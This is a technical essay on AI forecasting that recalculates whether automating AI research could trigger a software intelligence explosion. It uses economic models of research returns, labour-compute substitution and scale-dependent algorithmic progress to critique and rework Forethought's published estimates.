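This is about 32x a year, or a doubling every 2.4 months. If the labour share is a half, the break-even rate falls to 2.15, or 8.6x a year. The table shows how strongly the result depends on that share. The values of 0.25 and 0.41 correspond to the ends of Ho and Whitfill's range for compute's share of spending, and a labour share of one means experiments need no compute.

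| Labour share (α) | r_cog at 3x a year | r_cog at 10x a year | Break-even g_A | Break-even gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 4.75 | 116x |
| 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 3.45 | 32x |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 2.72 | 15x |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.07 | 2.15 | 8.6x |
| 1.00 | 1.29 | 2.71 | 0.85 | 2.3x |

The labour share barely affected r when both inputs were growing at similar rates, but here, varying it within a range that Ho and Whitfill consider reasonable moves the break-even rate from 15x to 116x a year. With a share of a third, only MIRI's weighted average efficiency estimate of 60x a year gives an r_cog above one (1.19). Adjusting compute spending for falling hardware prices raises the break-even rate to about 53x a year.

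An r_cog below one doesn't rule out a large one-off speed-up. If automation multiplied research labour by a thousand and α were a third, research input would rise tenfold.

### Correcting an r that left compute out

Multiplying r by the labour share (α) is the right correction only if the denominator of r includes compute growth. The r of 0.96 was calculated this way, so multiplying it by a third gives the correct value, 0.32. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone gives an r of 1.29, and multiplying that by a third gives 0.43, which is too high because the 1.29 includes progress that came from extra compute. The right factor in this case is labour's share of the growth in research input, α g_L / (α g_L + (1−α) g_K), which is about a quarter here and reduces 1.29 to 0.32.

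If compute had stayed constant during the years of measurement, g_K would be zero and r_cog would equal g_A/g_L. Dividing g_A by staff growth would then need no correction, because the forecast also assumes constant compute.

It is harder to tell whether paper counts measure only labour or also reflect compute. Ho and Whitfill divide their paper-based estimates by three, which lowers the one for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all of them below one. This is right if papers reflect compute as well as labour, for example because researchers with more chips publish more. If papers measure only labour, the correction should be larger. An r of 1.89 corresponds to growth in papers of roughly 0.58 a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a growth rate of 4.1x a year, or 1.41 in log units, for the training compute of notable models. If experiment compute grew as fast,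 r_cog for language models would be about 0.32, the same as the estimate from OpenAI's figures. The exact match is a coincidence, but it suggests that much of the gap between the two uncorrected estimates could come from how compute enters each one.

### Complements, substitutes and a ceiling on speed

Cobb-Douglas assumes that more labour always raises research input by the same percentage. But a laboratory with a million researchers and one chip would probably gain nothing from a second million. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows for this:

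I = [αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When labour becomes one per cent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is one and ρ is zero. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one.

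If the two inputs are complements, research input has a ceiling when compute is fixed. With both inputs measured relative to their present amounts, L, K and I all start at one. As L rises without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and research input approaches (1−α)^(1/ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, assumes a labour share of a half and treats this ceiling as the maximum speed of software progress relative to today's. The last column of the table gives the ceiling for a labour share of a third.

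| ρ | σ | Maximum speed, α = 0.5 | Maximum speed, α = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2x | 1.5x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6x | 2.8x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32x | 7.6x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024x | 58x |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

These maximum speeds do not yet account for ideas getting harder to find. Once research input is close to its ceiling, further efficiency gains barely increase it, while the A^(−β) term in the Jones law keeps falling, so growth must slow down however high r was initially. In the notation used here, Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion requires r above one if the inputs are substitutes and r_cog above one in the Cobb-Douglas case. If the inputs are complements, it requires β below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then also cause an explosion.

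Growth can still accelerate at first when labour and compute are complements. It accelerates as long as r times the current labour share, r_cog, is above one. With complements, the labour share in the CES function falls as labour becomes more abundant relative to compute. Suppose r is 4 and the labour share starts at a third, so r_cog starts at 1.33. Acceleration then ends once labour has grown 7.6-fold if ρ is −0.2, or less than threefold if ρ is −0.4.

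If the inputs are substitutes, the labour share rises instead, and the fixed-compute returns rise from r_cog towards the uncorrected r. The conclusion is the same for Ho and Whitfill's figures, because the uncorrected r of 0.96 is also below one. But at a higher efficiency estimate of 6x a year, r is 1.56, so an explosion is possible if labour can replace compute easily enough.

### Evidence from four laboratories

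Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If a company minimises its costs, the CES function implies

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over these years, and compute per employee rose more than proportionally. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

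Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models. As those models grow, each useful experiment takes more compute. In this version the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, E, which is proportional to research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. The equation becomes

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T + constant

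where T is training compute. The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The answer changes because the two versions use prices that moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute got cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment got more expensive relative to wages. In both versions, companies shifted their spending towards compute. This shift suggests that compute can replace labour if compute was getting cheaper, but that companies can't do without it if it was getting more expensive.

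Random error is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Even with standard errors that allow for poor data (0.66 for the raw-compute estimate and 0.42 for the frontier-experiments estimate), the two estimates are on opposite sides of 1, each more than two standard errors away. Standard errors based on only four companies are unreliable, but the choice of input clearly matters more than sampling error.

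A weakness in the data particularly affects the frontier-experiments version. Whitfill and Wu had no direct series for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in the ratio would not change σ. (The error could be large, given the estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute.) But if research compute K is always a third of training compute T, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, and T is on both sides of the equation. Cancelling it leaves an estimate of σ that depends only on whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when labour was relatively expensive. They did not employ fewer, so σ came out near zero. But a fast-growing company might keep hiring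 as wages rise for many reasons other than a low σ.

This also weakens an argument for preferring the frontier-experiments version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ. But because research compute was calculated directly from training compute, the estimate could easily change even if that version were right. Their alternative checks gave similar results, but they interpret both versions cautiously. The study is better evidence that the definition of an experiment matters than that σ is near zero.

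### Whether researchers could get by with less compute

One reason Forethought gives for expecting only mild bottlenecks is that researchers could learn from ever smaller experiments and extrapolate the results. The history of language models offers mixed support for this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer already beat the older LSTM by 7.9x in very small training runs, so a researcher with little compute could have seen that it was better, though not by how much.

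The other case is how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Influential recommendations from 2020, named after their lead author, Jared Kaplan, allocated too much compute to model size, partly because they were based on small models. Work on a model called Chinchilla corrected the mistake in 2022. At 2023 levels of compute, following the older advice would have required about 3.7 times as much compute as necessary. Small experiments can therefore identify a better design and still mislead researchers about how to use it at scale.

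In a guest post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson argues that the leading companies' "small" experiments are no longer very small. An experiment on hundreds of modern chips is small next to a full training run, but it uses far more compute than almost anyone had a few years ago. If experiments of this size are enough to find the best ideas, a company could keep running them even if it stopped adding chips. This supports Forethought's view that full-scale experiments are unnecessary, but it doesn't show that researchers can keep making their experiments smaller.

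Forethought also argues that the real research input is experiments, not compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so labour and experiments would both grow during an explosion. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, this means replacing K with AK. Because labour is also proportional to A, research input is then proportional to A, and the threshold returns to the original one of r above one.

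That seems to cancel the correction, but experiments were getting cheaper in the past too. Their number therefore grew at g_K + g_A, and r has to be recalculated with this in the denominator:

r = g_A / (α g_L + (1−α)(g_K + g_A)) = 1.1 / 1.88 ≈ 0.58

Setting r to one and rearranging gives α g_A = α g_L + (1−α) g_K, which is the earlier break-even condition, so the required rate is still 32x a year. In the Cobb-Douglas case, experiments that need less compute change how a forecaster describes the feedback loop but not whether it explodes, because past efficiency growth already includes their benefit.

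The argument is much stronger against a CES ceiling. If efficiency gains increase the number of experiments as fast as the number of researchers, neither input stays fixed and there is no ceiling. Sceptics can reply that useful experiments have to keep pace with frontier training runs. As Whitfill and Wu note, better algorithms make experiments and frontier training runs more productive by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays the same.

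Forethought replies that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer of these experiments than before, yet progress hasn't slowed. This is a useful test, but the number of researchers rose quickly over the same decade, which could have hidden a mild bottleneck. A worldwide count is also weak evidence about individual companies, since a laboratory that always spends half its compute on experiments one-thousandth the size of its largest run can do the same number every year. The measured rate of progress may also have held up partly because training runs were growing.

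The changing ratio of compute to labour provides another test. Suppose compute per researcher has risen 10,000-fold since the early 2010s, which is plausible because the compute used to train language models rose by about seven orders of magnitude in a decade. If ρ were −0.4, spending on compute relative to labour would have fallen 40-fold. A company that now spends twice as much on compute as on researchers would then have spent about 80 times as much at the start, and no AI laboratory had a budget like that. This is good evidence against strong complementarity between labour and raw compute, in line with Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58. It is much weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, because the number of these per researcher has changed far less.

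The economic estimates of ρ, which range from −1.2 to −0.15, mostly describe how adding workers affects output over short periods, in data where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. An explosion would change that ratio by orders of magnitude. The estimates also don't account for workers becoming smarter or faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as their company's best. This is a small sample of guesses, but it fits the reasonable view that researchers with better judgement can need fewer experiments.

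Davidson finds a maximum speed below 10x implausible and doubts one below 30x, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. With a labour share of a third, a ceiling of 30x would require a ρ of about −0.12, so his judgement about speed matters more than any particular value of ρ. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year. His arguments are a good reason not to apply estimates from manufacturing to AI research, but they are weaker support for an r_cog above one, because it is 0.32 on Ho and Whitfill's figures even without a ceiling.

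### Efficiency gains at a fixed scale

Freezing compute may also affect the numerator of r, because part of the measured efficiency growth comes from using older innovations in ever larger training runs. Researchers call an innovation scale-dependent if it saves a larger proportion of compute in larger runs.

A revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports training transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and fits a curve to the results for each design. Loss, minus the error that no model could avoid, scales as compute to the power of −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The paper extrapolates this advantage to about 77x at 2017 levels of compute and, even with Kaplan's recommendations, to 352x at 2023 levels. Undoing most of the main improvements to the transformer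 since 2017 barely changed its exponent.

The revision lowers the total gain for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930x to 3,360x, or 2.1x a year (g_A = 0.74). The transformer and the move to Chinchilla's recommendations, both scale-dependent, account for 88 per cent of the total in log terms. The remaining gain is a factor of 2.6, including a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites other work suggesting that the mixture-of-experts gain also grows with scale. If so, the scale-dependent share would be about 97 per cent.

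Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reach a similar conclusion from published results and small tests. They call an innovation compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at larger scales. They estimate a gain of 20x to 50x for the transformer, based on the compute that earlier translation systems needed for similar performance. In their tests on small models, three compute-independent innovations gave a combined gain of 3.5x, while the compute-dependent ones had a negative effect at the smaller size and roughly no net effect at the larger one.

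Josephson, one of the paper's authors, writes in the Epoch AI post that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain. That figure makes sense only as a comparison of raw multipliers. The paper's estimates for the transformer, sparse attention (a way to process long texts with less compute) and mixture-of-experts models multiply to between about 670x and 2,450x, compared with 3.5x for compute-independent innovations. In log terms, the appropriate measure for g_A, the compute-dependent share is about 85 per cent, close to the 88 per cent in the other study.

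Cutting g_A by 88 per cent for a fixed-compute forecast would be a mistake, because a scale-dependent innovation still has value when compute stops growing. A laboratory that stopped adding compute and then invented the transformer would get the full gain for its scale, but would miss the further growth in that gain that comes with larger training runs.

The size of that loss depends on the baseline model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of identical mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series appears to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, a g_A of 0.49, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x, a g_A of zero. At 0.49 a year, the apparent gain from 2017 to 2023 is 2.9 log units, a little over a third of the paper's total of 8.1.

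Forethought's notes instead hold compute at 10^18 operations, a small training run by current standards. With the paper's earlier figures, this lowers the total gain from 21,400x to 155x and lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, which roughly halves g_A. An explosion would start from much larger training runs, where the transformer has a greater advantage over older designs, so the cut of a third is probably closer to the right correction.

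Reducing the usual rate of 1.1 by a third to a half leaves about 0.55 to 0.7, or 1.7x to 2x a year. With the other figures unchanged, r_cog falls from 0.32 to between 0.16 and 0.2. This doesn't double-count the problem, because the labour share covers the experiments that researchers can run, while the cut to g_A covers the size of the models that use their discoveries. The same cut would also bring r_cog below one in the case of a 10x rate and a labour share of a half, where it was 1.07.

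The extrapolation behind these cuts is fragile. Epoch AI objects that it extends small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. In the researchers' own checks, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 operations, gives a total gain from 485x to 35,860x, or a g_A of 0.56 to 0.95. Little earlier work exists on how best to train large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

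It is also unclear whether the cut applies to recent progress. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used small models to compare improvements in model design between 2019 and 2025 with improvements in training data, and found that the data mattered more. Gains from better data could continue with a fixed number of chips. But tests on small models understate design improvements that help only at scale, and Forethought's notes cite a study in which the benefit of filtering data disappeared with enough compute.

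Scale-dependence could even make an explosion more likely, as Forethought's notes point out. If larger training runs make new kinds of innovation worthwhile, past progress at small scales is a poor guide to what remains to be found at the scale where compute stops growing. A company that stopped adding chips after a huge expansion might still have many such innovations to discover. Nobody has measured how many there are, so this possibility justifies a wider range for g_A but not a higher central value.

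## Reworking a published forecast with different efficiency estimates

Forethought published its forecast of a software intelligence explosion in two parts. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson asked whether progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated AI research. In August, Davidson and Houlden estimated how fast and how large the explosion would be. Both papers include their calculations, so a reader can substitute a different efficiency estimate and see how it affects the conclusions.

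Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is 1 to 4, which they lower to 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays constant. The Cobb-Douglas correction gives the same halving if the labour share is a half and labour and experiment compute grew equally fast, though Eth and Davidson don't derive theirs from a formula. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in the new range on a logarithmic scale, the chance of acceleration is 50 per cent, because the middle of the range on that scale is one. With a labour share of a third, the range would be 0.33 to 1.33 and the chance would be 21 per cent.

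### A doubling time that doesn't affect r

Eth and Davidson also conclude that software efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between two figures for language models. They consider the eight-month doubling time for training too slow because it leaves out fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of a given quality halves every 3.6 months, which they consider too fast because it partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

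Eth and Davidson use the six-month figure only to guess that full automation might shorten the doubling time to a month or two. They base r on separate estimates for computer vision (1.4), chess, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. They add a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general, which they get by dividing a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They then allow up to a doubling of r for techniques that add to the gains from better training, and up to another doubling for new capabilities.

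Someone who thinks six months is too fast therefore has no reason yet to dispute their range for r. If six months replaced the nine-month doubling time behind the computer vision estimate, with the same growth in the number of authors, the estimate would rise from 1.4 to 2.1. Dividing the same rate of efficiency improvement by the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute gives 1.21.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

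Davidson and Houlden start from a single value, the 1.4 for computer vision, and adjust it five times. Their final figure accounts for fixed compute, so it corresponds to r_cog, although they mostly call it r.

| Step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | none | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
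| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stays fixed | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before automation arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first step converts training efficiency into research labour. Davidson and Houlden measure software by the number of parallel copies that would be equally useful for research. When training efficiency doubles, a company can train a more capable model on the same chips and run a model of that quality on about 30 per cent less compute. They cite small machine-learning experiments suggesting that the two effects together produce about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggesting about 2.5. They use 2. This conversion is a more careful version of the one-for-one assumption that Chan and colleagues question, but it moves the estimate towards an explosion.

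The second step accounts for fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting. Davidson and Houlden point out that these can bring large gains, but that the gains may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The factor of 1.45 is a judgement that weighs both considerations.

The third step corrects for compute much less than a labour share of a third would. They argue that the most important experiments are near-frontier ones, whose number hasn't grown, and that post-training research depends less on large experiments. With the labour share of a half used in their own model, a factor of 0.75 means that the effective number of experiments grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. If the two had grown equally fast, the factor would be 0.5.

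For the fourth step, they return to the image recognition data. The estimate of 1.4 uses an efficiency doubling time of nine months, but Hernandez and Brown measured 16 months at a fixed level of accuracy. Davidson and Houlden treat the difference as the effect of growing hardware, since researchers could pick easy improvements at each new scale. They therefore multiply r by 9/16.

This is the most questionable step, because the two doubling times are statistically consistent and may differ for other reasons, such as the years they cover. Davidson and Houlden also acknowledge that holding accuracy fixed isn't the same as holding hardware fixed, since the compute needed for a given accuracy falls over time. A cut of 44 per cent is still plausible, because quite different evidence, on scale-dependent innovations in language models, suggested a cut of a third to a half.

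The same swap lowers the 1.4 to 0.79 when applied to it directly. A forecaster who started from the 16-month doubling time and made no other adjustment would therefore conclude that progress slows down. The published r ends up above one because the two upward steps together multiply the estimate by 2.9.

In the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its effective limits, the best efficiency it could ever reach on given hardware. They assume these limits are about ten orders of magnitude away, so an r of 1.7 falls by 0.17 for each order of magnitude of progress. They expect about three orders of magnitude by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5.

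Together the two upward steps multiply r by 2.9, and the three downward steps divide it by 3.4. These large adjustments nearly cancel, leaving r close to its starting value. A check in an appendix, based only on running efficiency, gives an r of about 1 to 2 and a fairly high chance that it exceeds 1. That check omits the three downward steps, which would lower the range to roughly 0.3 to 0.6.

### Moving the median

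Davidson and Houlden represent their uncertainty about r with a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, three times lower and three times higher than 1.2. Within those bounds, equal ratios are equally likely, so r is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. For a median m and the same width, the chance that r exceeds one is

P = 0.5 + ln(m) / (2 ln 3)

as long as one lies within the bounds. A median of 1.2 gives 58 per cent, the paper's "roughly 60 per cent".

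The threefold width is reasonable. A forecaster would get about the same width by combining the published error on the 1.4 with the five adjustments, if each independently had a 90 per cent chance of being right to within a factor of 1.5. The hard edges are less reasonable, because Ho and Whitfill's assumptions, applied to OpenAI's inputs, give fixed-compute returns of 0.32, a value to which this distribution assigns zero probability.

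The next table keeps the width fixed and changes one choice at a time. The final column relates to the paper's headline claim that an explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one. The values in that column come from a simplified version of the model, explained below.

| Change to the published chain | Median r | Chance that r exceeds one | Approximate chance of three years in one |
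|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58% | 58% |
| Leave out the 9/16 step | 2.1 | 84% | 83% |
| Value capability gains at 2.5 instead of 2 | 1.5 | 68% | 68% |
| Value capability gains at 1.7 instead of 2 | 1.0 | 51% | 50% |
| Cut r by a half for fixed compute | 0.8 | 39% | 38% |
| Halve the measured efficiency growth | 0.6 | 27% | 26% |
| Cut r to a third for fixed compute | 0.5 | 21% | 20% |

None of these changes is extreme. Davidson and Houlden themselves cite both values for capability gains, and these are enough to move the chance of acceleration from about even to about two in three. Leaving out the 9/16 step means trusting one image-recognition measurement over another, and it turns a forecast close to even into a confident one. Cutting r to a third instead of three quarters has an even larger effect in the opposite direction.

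The result also depends on the starting estimate. Davidson and Houlden mention that a preliminary analysis suggested a somewhat higher r for language models, but they did not adjust for it. If they had started from Ho and Whitfill's later estimate of 1.89, the same five steps would give a median of 1.6 and a 72 per cent chance that r exceeds one. The 9/16 step would then be hard to justify, because it corrects a measurement of image recognition that Ho and Whitfill's estimate doesn't use.

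### Faster progress in the past, less room in the future

Halving efficiency growth lowered the median to 0.6 in the table because the change applied only to the starting value. Efficiency growth also affects the last step, but in the opposite direction. If progress is slower, software will have moved less of the way toward its limits by 2030, so returns will have fallen less.

Let s be the true rate of progress divided by the rate that Davidson and Houlden assume. Before the last step, r is 1.7s. By 2030, software will have used up a share 0.3s of the distance to its limits, so the median is

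r = 1.7s (1 − 0.3s)

If progress is half as fast as assumed, r is 0.72 instead of 0.6, and the chance that it exceeds one is 35 per cent instead of 27. If progress is twice as fast, r rises only from 1.2 to 1.36, because software will have covered six tenths of the distance to its limits by 2030. r is highest, at about 1.42, when progress is two thirds faster than assumed. At three times the assumed rate, r falls to 0.51, because software would almost have reached its limits before automation began.

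A higher measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore doesn't always make an explosion more likely in this model. This is surprising, and I expect few readers who cite fast progress as evidence for an explosion to notice it.

The result depends on applying the same correction to two different measurements. The 1.7 is based on computer vision and the progress expected by 2030 is based on language models, so an error in one may not carry over to the other. But anyone who thinks software in general improves faster than these papers assume should change both.

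The penalty for fast progress is also probably too large. Davidson and Houlden's main estimate of the distance to the limits, about 11 orders of magnitude, starts from the software that exists when full automation arrives. The last step uses roughly the same distance for today's software, which is further from the limits. In a variant of the model that starts earlier, they add three orders of magnitude, for a total of 14. With that distance, r falls by 21 per cent instead of 30, and the median is 1.3, which gives a 63 per cent chance of acceleration. Earlier automation would have a similar effect. If software improves by only two orders of magnitude before full automation, the published chain gives a median of 1.4.

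### How far away the limits are

The limits also determine how long an explosion can last. Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to them in two parts, using human learning as an intermediate point. A brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, so 30 years of learning takes about 10^24 operations. They assume that training the first system to automate AI research will take 10^28. If that system does as much useful work per operation as a human expert, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than a human's. They widen this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

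The second part is the gap between human learning and the best possible learning. The Chinchilla rule of thumb is that a network should train on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. A brain has around 10^14 synapses but, at one piece of data a second, takes in only about 10^9 in 30 years. By that standard, a better-trained system could match the brain with four to five orders of magnitude less compute. Human experts also spend only a fraction of their time learning things relevant to their work, which Davidson and Houlden count as another factor of 3 to 10. Adding guesses for better data and better learning algorithms brings the second gap to 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, and the total to 6 to 16.

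The comparison with Chinchilla is weak evidence because, as the paper acknowledges, a brain may learn by different rules from a language model. The total is also far larger than any gain researchers have measured directly. However, the total affects how long progress accelerates more than whether it accelerates at all. If r starts at 1.2 and falls linearly, acceleration ends after a sixth of the distance, or just under two of the 11 orders of magnitude. If r starts at 2.1, acceleration continues for more than half the distance.

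### Speed and size

In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The exponent p equals αλ, and it describes how much faster research goes when the number of researchers working in parallel suddenly doubles. Their central value is 0.3, from a labour share of 0.5 and a λ of 0.6, though they know of no good evidence for it. At that value, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling about 3 per cent shorter than the last, and an r of 0.9 makes it about 2 per cent longer.

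In Davidson and Houlden's forecast, the first doubling takes 11 days. They start from a training-efficiency doubling time of eight or nine months, shorten it to six to account for post-training, and shorten it again to three because they count software in parallel copies. They then divide by the initial speed-up from full automation, which they put at between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.

The speed-up follows from defining full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI copies that each think 30 times as fast. Surveys of a handful of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10 to 28. The economic model used to calculate r gives 15, because 30 times as many researchers multiply the pace by 2.8 and 30 times the thinking speed multiplies it by 5.5. With a labour share of a third, those factors would be about 2 and 3.1, for a speed-up of about 6. A lower labour share therefore weakens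 the forecast by reducing both r and the initial speed-up.

The paper reports its results in years of AI progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden assume that software contributed half of that progress and doubled four times a year, so one year of overall progress is worth eight software doublings. The central distance to the limits, 11 years' worth, is then 88 doublings. (A footnote converts the distance at four doublings a year, but even the most distant limit would then allow only eight years of overall progress, which is incompatible with the published chance of ten.)

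The table follows their equations with the central values for everything except r.

| Starting r | Change in doubling time at the start | Acceleration lasts for | Highest pace compared with the start | Overall progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer | no doublings | 1x | 1.5 years |
| 0.9 | 2% longer | no doublings | 1x | 2.6 years |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 15 doublings | 1.3x | 4.4 years |
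| 2.1 | 10% shorter | 46 doublings | 24x | 9.8 years |

Progress in the first year rises gradually as r crosses one, from 2.6 years' worth at an r of 0.9 to 3.7 at an r of 1.1. Raising the initial speed-up from 2 to 32 has a larger effect, increasing the first year's progress from 1.1 to 6.7 years' worth at an r of 1.2. But r matters just as much when it is far from one, because a 10 per cent change in each doubling time compounds over dozens of doublings.

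### Testing the headline claims

Davidson and Houlden give a chance of about 60 per cent that an explosion would compress at least three years of progress into one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress at least ten. Their more detailed figures are 56 and 17 per cent.

These numbers can be obtained without the feedback loop. Suppose that software progress jumps to a faster pace when automation arrives and then stays at that pace. Three years of overall progress equal six years of software progress, so achieving them within one year takes a speed-up of at least six, which has a 60 per cent chance under the published distribution. Ten years would need a speed-up of 20, which has a 17 per cent chance. The agreement at ten years is a coincidence, since in the full model even a speed-up of 32 falls well short of ten years when r and the limits take their central values. The agreement at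 three years shows that cases in which progress accelerates and cases in which it slows down roughly balance at the published median.

The feedback loop adds more to the probability over shorter periods. At a constant pace, compressing three years of progress into four months would require an 18-fold speed-up, which has a 21 per cent chance. The published probability of that compression, which includes the loop, is 41 per cent.

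The balance at three years also disappears when the median changes. The simplified model behind the earlier table varies r and the initial speed-up, but fixes p and the distance to the limits at their central values. It gives a 58 per cent chance of three years of progress in one, close to the published 56. That outcome is practically impossible if r starts below 0.7, about as likely as not if r starts at one, and practically certain if r starts above 1.5. Its probability therefore closely tracks the chance that r exceeds one, and falls to 20 per cent with the larger compute correction.

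Measured efficiency growth also affects the headline forecast by changing software's share of recent progress. Training compute for notable models grew at a rate of 1.41, and the standard rate for language-model efficiency is 0.99, which makes software's share 41 per cent instead of 50. At a constant pace, the speed-up needed to fit three years of progress into one then rises from 6 to 7.3, and the chance of this happening falls from 60 to 53 per cent. The three-month doubling time, by contrast, has little net effect, because a faster rate shortens the first doubling but also raises the number of doublings that count as a year of progress.

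Davidson and Houlden tested two variants themselves. In one, companies spend part of each efficiency gain on shortening training runs. This barely changes the results, with a 57 per cent chance of three years of progress in one year and a 19 per cent chance of ten. In the other, the speed-up from automation builds up over five years. The median r is then 1.7, because the model no longer needs the cut for progress before automation, and the limits are further away. The chance of three years of progress in one year is similar, at 59 per cent, but the chance of ten rises to 32 per cent. Even in the paper's own tests, the ten-year claim is therefore less robust than the three-year claim.

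### Objections from readers

Some readers objected that the paper was more formal than its evidence justified. One said that many of the inputs were guesses and worried that people would mistake a simulation for a measurement. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines long and that writing it down lets others see and change the assumptions. He accepted that casual readers might overestimate the evidence, and removed the word "exactly" from a statement that the paper estimates how big an explosion would be. His defence of the model is convincing, because the calculations above would be impossible without it. The objection is stronger against the probabilities, which depend on adjustments that nobody has measured.

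The same reader asked why better learning algorithms should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than three million. Davidson agreed that this part was especially speculative and that the true uncertainty was wider than in the simulation. Another reader noticed that the listed gains over human learning added up to as many as 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 in the original text. Davidson kept the upper bound of 10 for the main results but reran the model with 16. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed.

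Another objection is that greater capability might not be convertible into parallel copies, since a brilliant researcher may have ideas that no number of average researchers would have. Davidson answered that the model needs only the value of small improvements, which it then combines in sequence. When he checked that value, his parameters implied that research becomes four times faster with every tenfold increase in effective training compute. A separate estimate, based on a survey of AI researchers, was only 2.2 times. He concluded that he might have given capability too much weight, in which case the factor of 2 in the first step of the chain should be lower.

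Readers also questioned whether automated researchers could reproduce the gains from better data. Much past progress came from using text that already existed on the internet, and adding researchers can't repeat that gain. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses, though he suggested that AI systems could write training material aimed at the skills they lack. If a third of the measured efficiency growth came from data that automated researchers couldn't replace, the median r would fall from 1.2 to 0.8, and the chance that it exceeds one from 58 to 40 per cent.

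## Checking the estimate against observed acceleration

AI companies already use AI in their research. If better models speed up research and faster research produces better models, progress should already be accelerating. A forecaster can look for that acceleration directly instead of calculating r from a disputed efficiency rate.

### What to expect while automation is partial

An r above one doesn't predict runaway progress yet. Let s be the percentage rise in total research input from one per cent more software efficiency. In the simplest model of full automation s is one, but today it is lower because people and experiment compute still supply much of the input. Progress keeps accelerating without outside help only if

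r × s > 1

so even an r of 2 isn't enough until s passes a half. If AI did all the cognitive work and labour's share of research input were a third, s would be a third, and r × s would equal the fixed-compute returns, r_cog.

AI can speed up progress well before this point, whatever the value of r. Suppose growth in people and chips raises research input at a constant rate g_X. Total input then grows at g_X + s g_A, and on the steady path of the Jones law

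g_A = r g_X / (1 − r s)

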